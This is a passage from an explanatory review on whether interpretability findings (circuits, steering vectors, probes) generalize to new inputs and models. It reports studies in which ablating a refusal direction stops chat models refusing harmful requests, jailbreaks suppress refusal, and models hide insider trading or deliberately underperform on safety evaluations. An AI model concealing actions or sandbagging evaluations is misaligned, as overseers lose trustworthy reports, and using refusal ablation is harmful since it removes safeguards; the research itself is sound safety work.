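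*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) found a similar problem with simplified copies of a model. The researchers trained small transformers on sequences of brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one still open. The researchers then simplified the attention in the second layer by keeping only the few directions along which the queries and keys varied most, a common step before interpreting a model.

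With four directions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on bracket structures from training. On new structures, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from it. The simplification seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and to lose finer distinctions. Another simplification, which made the attention head put all its weight on its best match, did slightly better than the original at depths greater than those in training, so someone studying it would have overestimated the original.

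The gap also appeared in models trained to continue Java code. Simplifying one attention head that copies earlier words left 75% of predictions for repeated words unchanged on Java, but as few as 61% on other programming languages. More deeply nested Java showed no visible gap.

A feature can matter for new inputs and still account for little of the variation in a model's activations on the old ones. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this on a small scale. When the researchers kept only the two main directions of a network's activations, accuracy was perfect on an easy feature, but accuracy on a harder one stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

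### Why a finding may fail on new inputs

The hypothetical direction that separates French from English newspaper sentences might stop working on text messages because it tracked accents, which people often leave out when they text. In that case, its label was wrong from the start, and more varied training data might have prevented the mistake.

Alternatively, the direction may represent French in newspapers, while the model recognises French text messages in another way, for example from slang. The original finding would still be true for newspapers, but the label "French" would be too broad.

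The experiment can also be flawed, because adding or removing the direction may give later layers activations unlike any they receive from real text. If so, the output mainly shows how the model reacts to abnormal activations.

Researchers can partly separate these causes. If a probe trained on both kinds of text works on both, the original probe may have learned a correlated property. If a new circuit search on text messages finds different parts, and the old circuit does not reproduce the behaviour there, the model is probably using another mechanism. If the result depends heavily on the strength of the intervention or on what replaces the removed activations, the intervention is suspect.

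### The indirect-object circuit on changed prompts

A well-studied test case is the circuit for sentences such as "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed some milk to". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI), because Mary is the indirect object of the second clause and John is its subject. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 Small does it using 26 attention heads. The main steps are:

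1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before, and where.
2. At the end of the prompt, S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") pick up this information and reduce the attention that later heads pay to John.
3. Name-mover heads copy whichever name they attend to into the output. With attention to John reduced, this is mostly Mary.

On Wang and colleagues' account, GPT-2 finds the names in the prompt, drops the repeated one and outputs the one that is left. If so, repeating both names should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence that repeated Mary's name, such as "Mary had a good day", the share of prompts on which GPT-2 preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. A similar sentence about John, whose name was already repeated, had no such effect (0.4%). The circuit helped them find this weakness, although they concede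 that someone could have found it without the circuit. But a model that only dropped repeated names would have no name left, and should be wrong about half the time rather than 23% of the time.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, investigated this discrepancy. They ran the full model and the original circuit on prompts that mentioned Mary once, twice or three times, and measured how much higher the logit for Mary was than the logit for John:

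| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the model on the prompts that its supposed algorithm can't solve. This happened because the researchers tested the circuit by ablating every connection outside it. Only John is repeated in the original prompts, so the circuit contains connections from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but none from a second "Mary". In the new prompts Mary is repeated too, but the ablation removes that information, so John is the only name left to suppress. One S-inhibition head divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names in the full model, but strongly favours John when the circuit runs alone.

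Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", after the second occurrence of the subject, and stress that the full model does not solve the task this way. The ablation set each replaced activation to an ordinary average, but the resulting combination of activations does not occur when the model runs normally, and that was enough to cause S2 hacking.

They then searched for a new circuit on each kind of prompt. All 26 heads reappeared, with ten more connections for each additional "Mary", and the new circuits had faithfulness scores of 0.77 and 0.78. The parts carried over to the new prompts, but the three-step description did not, because the heads now receive information about both names and something else must determine which one the model chooses. The order of the names seems to matter, since the model does better when Mary comes first and one early head attends mainly to whichever name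 came first.

Averages can also hide failures on ordinary versions of the original sentence. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) paired each of 1,000 normal prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, which supplied the replacement activations. For each of the million pairs, it measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's, which is 0 when the two are identical. For the IOI circuit, the average was 5.2 and the maximum 14.6. A circuit for completing a range of years was more robust, with an average of 2.1 and a maximum of 5.3. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's.

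Many of the worst IOI cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. But some of the divergence may have come from the replacement activations, because the researchers allowed the normal and corrupted prompts to mention different objects and places, which the original dataset did not. In a third circuit, for Python documentation, seven of the ten worst cases shared one corrupted prompt, and the output shifted towards a word in that prompt.

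### When variants of a task need different circuits

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the grammar, difficulty or subject matter. Using three models, they found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7, so 172 of 272 transfers (63%) succeeded. They counted a transfer as a failure whenever faithfulness fell by more than the estimated noise, so not every failure was large.

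Some circuits transferred poorly between variants of the same task. In one task, the model reads a list of objects and the boxes they are in, then says what is in a given box. For Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. By contrast, when the task was to continue a repeated sequence, circuits transferred in both directions between every pair of variants.

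A circuit can have high faithfulness on a varied set of prompts even if the model uses several mechanisms to handle them. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with box questions, they found one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. It was mostly a union of the circuits they found for each task separately. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Rai and colleagues recommend grouping prompts by their attribution scores before looking for circuits, and treating the groups as hypotheses.

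The same heads in a circuit can also pass different information to each other on different prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate IOI circuit for every prompt. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two groups according to whether Mary or John came first. One name-mover head appeared in both groups but received very different signals in each. When the correct name came second, the signals seemed to mark it as the second item in a pair. When it came first, they were more general cues about sentence structure. A language model produced these descriptions, which Franco and colleagues call suggestive. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed groups according to the wording of the prompt instead.

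Circuits made of different parts may still perform the same computation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports two groups of sentence templates for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small whose circuits had almost no connections in common, and concludes that it may not be possible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives a reason to be careful with that inference. It examines 75 circuits for copying sequences, extracted from five Pythia models using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised, but most of the connections that differed between them also helped with the other words. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

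The researchers also trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference. This makes it less likely that the tests were too weak. The researchers advise testing each circuit on all the conditions before concluding that the mechanisms differ. They also advise keeping only the connections the search selected, because keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

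### Steering that works on average

A steering vector can have the intended effect on average and the opposite effect on many individual inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) made vectors for 40 datasets about the behaviour and personality of language models. Each prompt was a question with two answers, one of which matched the behaviour. They added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other. They then fitted a straight line to this difference as a function of strength, and called its slope the steerability. A steerability of 2 means that each unit of strength raises the difference by 2, and a negative steerability means that the vector favours the answer that doesn't match the behaviour.

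In several datasets, nearly half of the inputs had negative slopes. The average slope can still be positive in such cases, since slopes of 3 and −1 average to 1.

Part of the variation depended on whether the matching answer was labelled A or B, or whether it was Yes or No, which had nothing to do with the behaviour. This bias remained even though Tan and colleagues had randomised the labels when they made the vectors. The labels explained much of the variance in some datasets, but in many others most of it remained unexplained. In those datasets, the behaviour may have no single linear direction, or it may be several behaviours.

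Steering vectors that worked on the original prompts mostly still worked when the researchers added instructions to show more or less of the behaviour. The rank correlation between steerability under the original and changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama-2-7b-Chat and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, although the effects were smaller on average. Transfer was somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because people often want to steer a model towards behaviour it does not normally show.

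Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found across 36 datasets that steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired training examples pointed in similar directions. A researcher can check this before steering. Seven styles of training prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, so a vector's effectiveness is weak evidence that its exact direction is special.

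Braun also cites earlier findings that strong steering can make the text worse. A large vector could do this by pushing activations outside their normal range or by changing several ordinary features at once. Researchers would have to compare the steered activations with those on real text to tell which, because both could produce bad text.

### One refusal direction or several

Refusal seemed to be a behaviour that a single direction controls. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, made a steering vector from harmful and harmless instructions. They scaled it to length one, giving a direction $\hat{r}$, and removed it from every activation $h$ at all layers and token positions:

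$$h' = h - (\hat{r} \cdot h)\,\hat{r}$$

Chat models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests without this intervention and far fewer with it. Adding the unscaled vector made them refuse harmless requests. The researchers concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

Neither experiment shows that the direction is the only one. Removing it can disable refusal even if refusal depends on several directions, just as removing one link breaks a chain. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They trained a set of vectors $b_1, \dots, b_k$ at right angles to one another, so that every combination

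$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

would work. Such a region is called a cone. To test a cone, they drew 256 directions from it and measured how often harmful requests succeeded after they had ablated each one. They found working cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

This is strong evidence against a unique refusal direction, but it does not show that there are five refusal mechanisms, because several directions may affect the same later computation. The researchers also found these directions by optimisation, and experiments by Makelov and colleagues showed that optimisation can find an effective direction that the model does not normally use. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues themselves argue that identifying distinct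 mechanisms requires looking at non-linear as well as linear effects.

Different kinds of refusal also have different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories, including unsafe requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and requests that lack necessary details. Steering along any of the directions had much the same effect, with the same trade-off between refusing more of the harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. However, several components of refusal remained after ablation. In this case, a direction from one category is enough to induce refusals, but not to remove refusal or to check that it is gone.

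Recognising harm and refusing are separate steps. In an experiment described in *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. A monitor that reads the refusal direction would miss these cases, but one that reads the harmfulness direction might catch them.

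### Probes for truth and deception

A lie detector has to work on lies that were not in its training data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two earlier kinds of truth probe and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways. For example, probes trained on ordinary statements did badly on the negations of those statements.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a probe has learned whether the words in a sentence usually go together:

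| Statement | True? | Do the words go together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No |

The probe classifies the first two statements correctly and the last two incorrectly. Adding "not" reveals the problem, which would stay hidden if we only tested the probe on more cities.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, obtained much better transfer. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B using two datasets, one of statements with instructions to be honest or deceptive and one of answers in simple role-play scenarios. The test sets included cases in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes caught 95–99% of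 deceptive responses when the threshold was set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat responses.

These are large changes of setting, so the probes had clearly learned more than the wording of the instructions. A low false-alarm rate on ordinary chat is weaker evidence of a low rate on honest text that discusses deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) extends this work by training separate probes on instructed and spontaneous deception and testing each on the other kind. It also reports that a direction that can be used to detect deception cannot always be used to control it.

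*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares probes for five types of truth, such as factual and ethical truth, in the same Llama model. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own type and transferred well to the other four. But the probes failed on sycophantic lies and "expectation-inverted" lies. Probes from earlier work also failed on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every dataset.

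The combined probe could succeed even if the model has no shared representation of truth, so correlated properties in the narrower training sets may not be to blame for poor transfer. Suppose truth varies along a direction $u$ in factual statements and along a perpendicular direction $w$ in sycophantic answers. A probe for $u + w$ will work on both. Probes transferred better between ordinary truths and sycophancy in base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant, than in chat models. This partly supports the explanation based on separate directions, since the later training seems to have moved sycophancy into different directions.

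Correlated properties explain some failures. Yoo and Skapars (2026) found in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* that the directions a deception probe weighted most seemed to encode surface features of its training set. They divided the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into principal components, the directions along which the training examples vary most. Probes restricted to the right few components did almost as well on three new datasets as probes trained on those datasets.

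The right components are hard to find in advance. When a language model chose them by reading examples, the restricted probe closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the best achievable result on an insider-trading test, but only 25% on a test of deliberate underperformance.

A failed probe does not show that the information is missing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reviews several examples. In one, probes on a 27-billion-parameter model did no better than chance after a change of style alone. In another, researchers trained probes on lies that models were instructed to tell, then applied them to models that had learned to deceive without instructions. The probes worked on one model but failed on another, whose written reasoning and final answer did not match.

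Perfect transfer can also be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about history scored 1.000 on lies about geography and science. But each domain had only 12 facts and all the lies used the same template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template. The researchers acknowledge this and say that a stricter test would change the format of the lies.

### What successful transfers have in common

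Some circuits have passed fairly demanding tests on new inputs. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a circuit for subject-verb agreement carried over to other templates, natural sentences, 13 new subjects and 36 new pairs of verbs. Copying activations from one template to another also had about the same effect as copying them within a template, except that activations from the simplest template did not work well in the others.

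*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies models that grade text. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits for the original and reworded instructions shared 75% of their connections. Random circuits shared less than 5%, and circuits from two halves of the same data shared 65–70%, so the rewording changed the circuit no more than a new sample would have.

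In these cases, and for the copying circuits that transferred between common and rare words, the new inputs had different words but the model could find the answer in the same way. In most of the large failures, the model had to do something different, such as find the eighth object instead of the first, or choose between two repeated names. Similarly, truth probes often transfer to new subject matter, but fail when negation or sycophancy changes how truth relates to the rest of the text.

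It is hard to predict which changes will matter. Putting an adverb before the verb was the only change to the sentence that made the agreement circuit fail, even though it does not affect which noun the verb must agree with. Likewise, the circuits in GPT-2 Small fall into two groups depending on the order of two names, although that order does not affect who receives the milk.

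## Applying a finding to other models

Most interpretability findings come from a single trained network, but researchers usually want to learn about language models in general. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding which findings should carry over to unexamined models. Trott's later blog post, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, gives an invented example. Suppose a researcher finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M keep track of which adjectives belong to which noun. If someone retrains the model with a new seed, there is no reason to expect the same two heads to do this, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. A broader claim, such as that small transformers have heads of this kind somewhere in their middle layers, could be true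 of other models, but one network is very little evidence for it.

Researchers have also studied only a narrow sample of networks. Sharkey and colleagues observe that the vast majority of mechanistic work has used three model families: convolutional networks for images, text models based on BERT and text models based on GPT. They distinguish between transferring methods and transferring conclusions. Some methods developed for transformers also work on other architectures, but a method can work on two models and give different results. The universality hypothesis is that different networks learn similar features and circuits. Researchers could build a catalogue of circuits and look them up in each new model if the hypothesis is largely true, but they would have to start again with every model that matters if it is mostly false.

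### What two models could have in common

To test the hypothesis, researchers have to decide what counts as the same circuit in two networks. Trott proposes five axes of correspondence, borrowing from neuroscientists, who face a similar problem because no two brains are identical.

| Axis | What the two models share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The parts do the same job | Ablating certain heads stops either model from continuing a repeated sequence |
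| Developmental | The parts appear at the same stage of training | The heads form after about 2 billion tokens in both |
| Positional | The parts are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | The heads are halfway up a 6-layer model and a 24-layer one |
| Relational | The parts connect to the same kinds of parts | The heads read from heads that attend to the previous token |
| Configurational | The weights or activations have the same geometry | Both models arrange the days of the week in a circle |

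Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, correspond across many models on the first four axes. Trott knows of no study that has tested them on the fifth.

Trott's own experiment studied an even simpler component, the "1-back" head, which attends from each token to the one before it. Trott measured how much attention every head paid to the previous token in sentences from ten English stories. The experiment covered four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each size and 16 checkpoints during training. In all four sizes, strong 1-back attention appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Its growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Larger models developed it somewhat earlier and faster, and reached higher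 values. The location of the heads was less consistent. In Pythia-14M, the strongest ones formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others.

The shared starting point is more informative than the correlations, because any two curves that start low, rise at about the same time and level off will correlate strongly. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not ablate them, so the experiment did not test the functional axis. All 36 networks had the same kind of architecture and training data. Trott chose this easy case because if findings did not generalise here, findings about more complex mechanisms would be unlikely to.

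### Neurons and circuits that recur

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) had earlier looked for individual neurons that recur when only the seed changes. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, they ran five GPT-2 models with different seeds on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model with the most strongly correlated activations. They subtracted from each correlation the best one they could get after randomly mixing the other model's neurons, and called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged across the other models, was above 0.5.

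Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium (about 1.3%) passed the threshold for universality, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 Small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. Most of the universal neurons were easy to interpret. Some were active on a particular letter, one on tokens that follow a comma and another on medical text. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, but the result suggests that a neuron described in one model may have no counterpart in another. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that universal neurons appear early in training and mostly remain universal, and that setting them to zero changes the model's predictions more than zeroing other neurons.

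Two networks can represent much the same information without having matching neurons, since each may spread it over its neurons differently. Features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are also hard to match across networks, because many features differ even between SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds.

The results for circuits were more encouraging. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues searched for circuits at many points during the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The heads that did a given job sometimes changed. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 began copying names into the output after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. The model's performance held up because other heads took over.

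To find out whether the algorithm had also changed, the researchers returned to indirect object identification (IOI), the task with Mary and John. For each step in the explanation by Wang and colleagues, they measured the effect of ablating the heads that were supposed to provide the information. They divided this by the effect of ablating every component that could have provided it. The resulting ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. The ratios stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

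But Pythia-160M's circuit, unlike the larger models' circuits, had no duplicate-token heads. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of words that have already appeared, make the right answer less likely in GPT-2 but more likely in Pythia. Tigges and colleagues checked the algorithm in this detail only for IOI, which small models can solve, and they expect that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms. All their models also came from one family and were trained on the same data.

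### Two ways to add on a clock

Even a very simple task can have more than one solution. In modular addition, numbers wrap around after a maximum, so on a 12-hour clock 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. They describe two algorithms that such networks can learn, both of which begin by placing each number on a circle.

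**The clock algorithm** adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The network stores each number as a pair of coordinates, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, so it has to multiply coordinates to add the angles:

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

Attention can perform the multiplication. The network then gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$, which is highest for the correct answer.

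**The pizza algorithm** averages the two points, which requires no multiplication. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies inside the circle, at an angle of 15° and a distance of 0.26 from the centre. The numbers 6 and 7 also add up to 1, and their midpoint is at 195°, a distance of 0.97 from the centre. These midpoints are on opposite sides of the centre but on the same line through it, and so is the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 1. Doubling the angle gives 30° in both cases, since 2 × 195° = 390°. The MLP can do the doubling with absolute values, which are easy for it to compute. The score for each answer is

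$$\left|\cos\frac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\right| \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$$

The extra factor at the front is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It makes the pizza algorithm unreliable when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. For 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, the midpoint is at the centre, so the information about the answer is lost. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. One pizza network was 32.8% accurate when Zhong and colleagues left it with a single circle, and 91.4% accurate with three.

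The extra factor also lets researchers tell the algorithms apart, because a pizza network's confidence in the right answer should depend on the difference between the two inputs. The researchers found this dependence in a network whose attention they had fixed at a constant value. When they isolated one circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's outputs and the clock formula explained 75%. They then varied how much of the normal attention a network could use. Networks with little of it tended to learn the pizza algorithm and those with more tended to learn the clock, though the switching point depended on the network's width. Some networks seemed to combine the two. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and Zhong and colleagues left the others for later study.

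### One algorithm at a higher level

Two papers from 2025 dispute that these networks are a counterexample to universality. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are both versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

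In their account, each neuron in the first layer narrows down the answer in a similar way. It is active when the answer is in a group of numbers close together on one of the circles. The numbers are in a different order on each circle, so the groups differ too. Many wrong answers get support from one circle, but only the right answer gets full support from all of them. The match with the theorem is approximate because 59 is prime, so the numbers can't be divided into exact remainder groups.

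This theory predicts that the number of circles needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this in clock networks, pizza networks and MLPs. The exception was MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, which used nearly every available frequency, about half as many as there are possible answers. They also replaced the neurons in networks of one to four layers with simple wave functions, in many cases without reducing accuracy.

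In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers go further and argue that the clock does not arise naturally. They examined the inputs to the MLP neurons in a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. If the clock network had already added the angles, its inputs should form a circle, but in both networks they formed the same filled disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results.

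The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the networks' outputs still need an explanation. On their scale, where a low value means that confidence depends strongly on the difference between the inputs, the pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. The networks can share a representation in one layer and still differ in how they turn it into an answer. Whether that makes them examples of one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the description includes:

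| Claim about a network that adds 59 numbers | Where it holds |
|---|---|
| A particular neuron is most active when the answer is near 30 | Usually only in that network |
| The network uses three particular circles | In some training runs |
| It is less confident when the inputs are on opposite sides of a circle | Mainly in networks with weak attention |
| Its neurons follow waves, and several frequencies together single out the answer | In MLPs and transformers of one to four layers |
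| It adds correctly | In every network that has learned the task |

The claims lower in the table apply to more networks but are less specific about each one. For example, we can predict which sums a network will do worse on if we know that it uses the pizza algorithm, but not if we know only that it combines several frequencies. A very abstract claim may therefore generalise just because almost nothing would contradict it. The theory by McCracken and colleagues avoids this to some extent, since the number of circles could have turned out to grow faster.

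### Tests on newer and larger models

Studies of language models have also found more agreement on general descriptions than on details. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a circuit in Qwen2.5 in which some heads identify which context a sequence comes from and induction heads use this information. The researchers repeated part of the analysis on Gemma2, Llama3.2, SmolLM3 and Qwen3. In each model, they ablated the heads from which a probe could read the context with an accuracy above 85%, regardless of the heads' positions. The results were very consistent with those for Qwen2.5. By contrast, *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) compared the structure of modular-arithmetic circuits across GPT-2, Pythia and Llama and found a similarity of only 52–82%.

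Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, reached a more negative conclusion. The study compared three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative MLPs in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns and ablated them. On IOI, the share of prompts for which the right name was the top prediction changed by these percentage points:

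| Ablated heads | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Name-mover heads | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different type of head had the largest harmful effect in each model. Among the twelve combinations of four tasks and three models, no two had both the same most important head type and a similar effect from it. Xu concludes that the procedure carries over to new models but the circuit does not.

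Judging by the top prediction exaggerates the disagreement. OLMoE's top prediction was often not a name, but the model preferred the right name to the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts. Ablating the S-inhibition heads reduced the right name's lead from 3.95 to 0.95 logits, so these heads matter in OLMoE as well. In Pythia, ablating the name-mover and S-inhibition heads together reversed the model's preference. The familiar types of head therefore seem to contribute in all three models, but to different degrees. Another reason for caution is that Xu found that GPT-2 Small preferred the right name on only 57% of prompts, while Wang and colleagues found that it did so on more than 99% of very similar ones.

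In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) attributes differences between models to the design of their attention. Pythia's heads each compute their own keys and values, while Qwen2.5 shares them within groups of heads, as is now common in large models. Venkatesh counted how many heads had to be ablated to remove 80% of performance. In Pythia, the count was two to five for IOI and 50 to 135 for factual questions that all models in the family could answer. In Qwen2.5, it was one for both tasks and depended little on size across models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

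Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training procedures. The counts are also hard to compare because ablating one shared set of values in Qwen2.5-1.5B affects six heads. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head was in the first layer for both tasks, so ablating it may have disrupted text processing in general. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) also found a difference between the two designs, but in the opposite direction. Intervening on a single head could change 43–63% of answers in models whose heads have separate keys and values, but only 20% in models whose heads share them.

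Estimates for non-transformers vary even more. Mamba is a state-space model, which updates a fixed-size summary as it reads text instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. Oruganti (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, reports that 99.98% of Mamba's SAE features have a counterpart in Pythia. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that only 5% of features transfer between Mamba and transformers. The first figure counts any match with a similarity above 0.35, which is a lenient threshold when each feature can match any feature in a whole dictionary. In the second study, the similarity was 0.78 for activations but only 0.23 for function, so features that are active on the same text may still have different effects.

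The studies also disagree about which layers are most alike across models. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports a similarity of 0.875 for the layers before a model reaches a decision and 0.274 for those after it, so it predicts that findings about how models process their input will transfer and that findings about late-layer reasoning will not. But *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026), which compares four transformers and Mamba using a different measure, found the strongest agreement at the final layer. The gap between Mamba and the transformers was also largest at that layer, and it was almost zero three quarters of the way through the network. Similar representations are only indirect evidence about circuits, and these results do not yet provide a reliable rule for where to expect the same circuits.

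The results may be mixed partly because universality covers several properties. *What, Where, and How* (2026) splits it into separate questions for models that process computer code, and gets different answers. For example, the ranking of programming languages by how much they share was consistent across the models, but the amount they share varied.

### How many models, and which ones

One model is enough to show that some transformer uses a mechanism, or that not all of them do. Showing that most models use it takes many more. Suppose researchers could draw models at random from the population they care about. If a share $s$ lacks the mechanism, the probability of finding it in all $n$ models is $(1-s)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% gives the largest share that is still plausible given the evidence. After finding the mechanism in five out of five models, it could still be missing from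 up to 45% of the population. After 20 out of 20, it could be missing from up to 14%. Lowering that limit to 5% requires finding it in 59 out of 59.

Trott notes that companies and researchers build models for their own purposes, not to represent all possible models. Existing models are therefore not a random sample. Models from one family often share their data and design, so they are not independent either. The 36 networks in Trott's study are good evidence about changes of seed in small Pythia models, but they all have the same training data, so they provide only one example of its effect. A claim about transformers in general needs evidence from models by several developers, with different data, sizes and attention designs, and preferably from mixture-of-experts and reasoning models as well. A claim about language models in general also needs evidence from models that are not transformers.

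To explain why a mechanism differs between models, researchers need to compare models that differ in only one respect. OLMo and OLMoE come close, since they have similar training data and differ mainly in the use of experts. But with only one network of each, a difference in the mechanism might be due to the random seed. Training each design with several seeds would show how much the mechanism varies when the architecture stays the same. Researchers should also define the mechanism before they look for it in new models, because a definition they can adjust for each model is much easier to satisfy.

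A developer who wants to monitor one model can repeat the analysis on it and does not need a claim about all models. Trott discusses the objection that automated tools will make repeating the analysis routine, and replies that researchers would still need a theory to make sense of the similarities and differences they found. Findings from other models can also reduce the work. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) uses the circuit in a small model to predict the one in a larger model. The predictions worked best from a 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model to a 3-billion-parameter one, and less well across bigger gaps in size and for Qwen-2.5. Some of the predicted circuits were more faithful than those found by analysing the larger model directly.

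## Tests on models whose mechanism is known in advance

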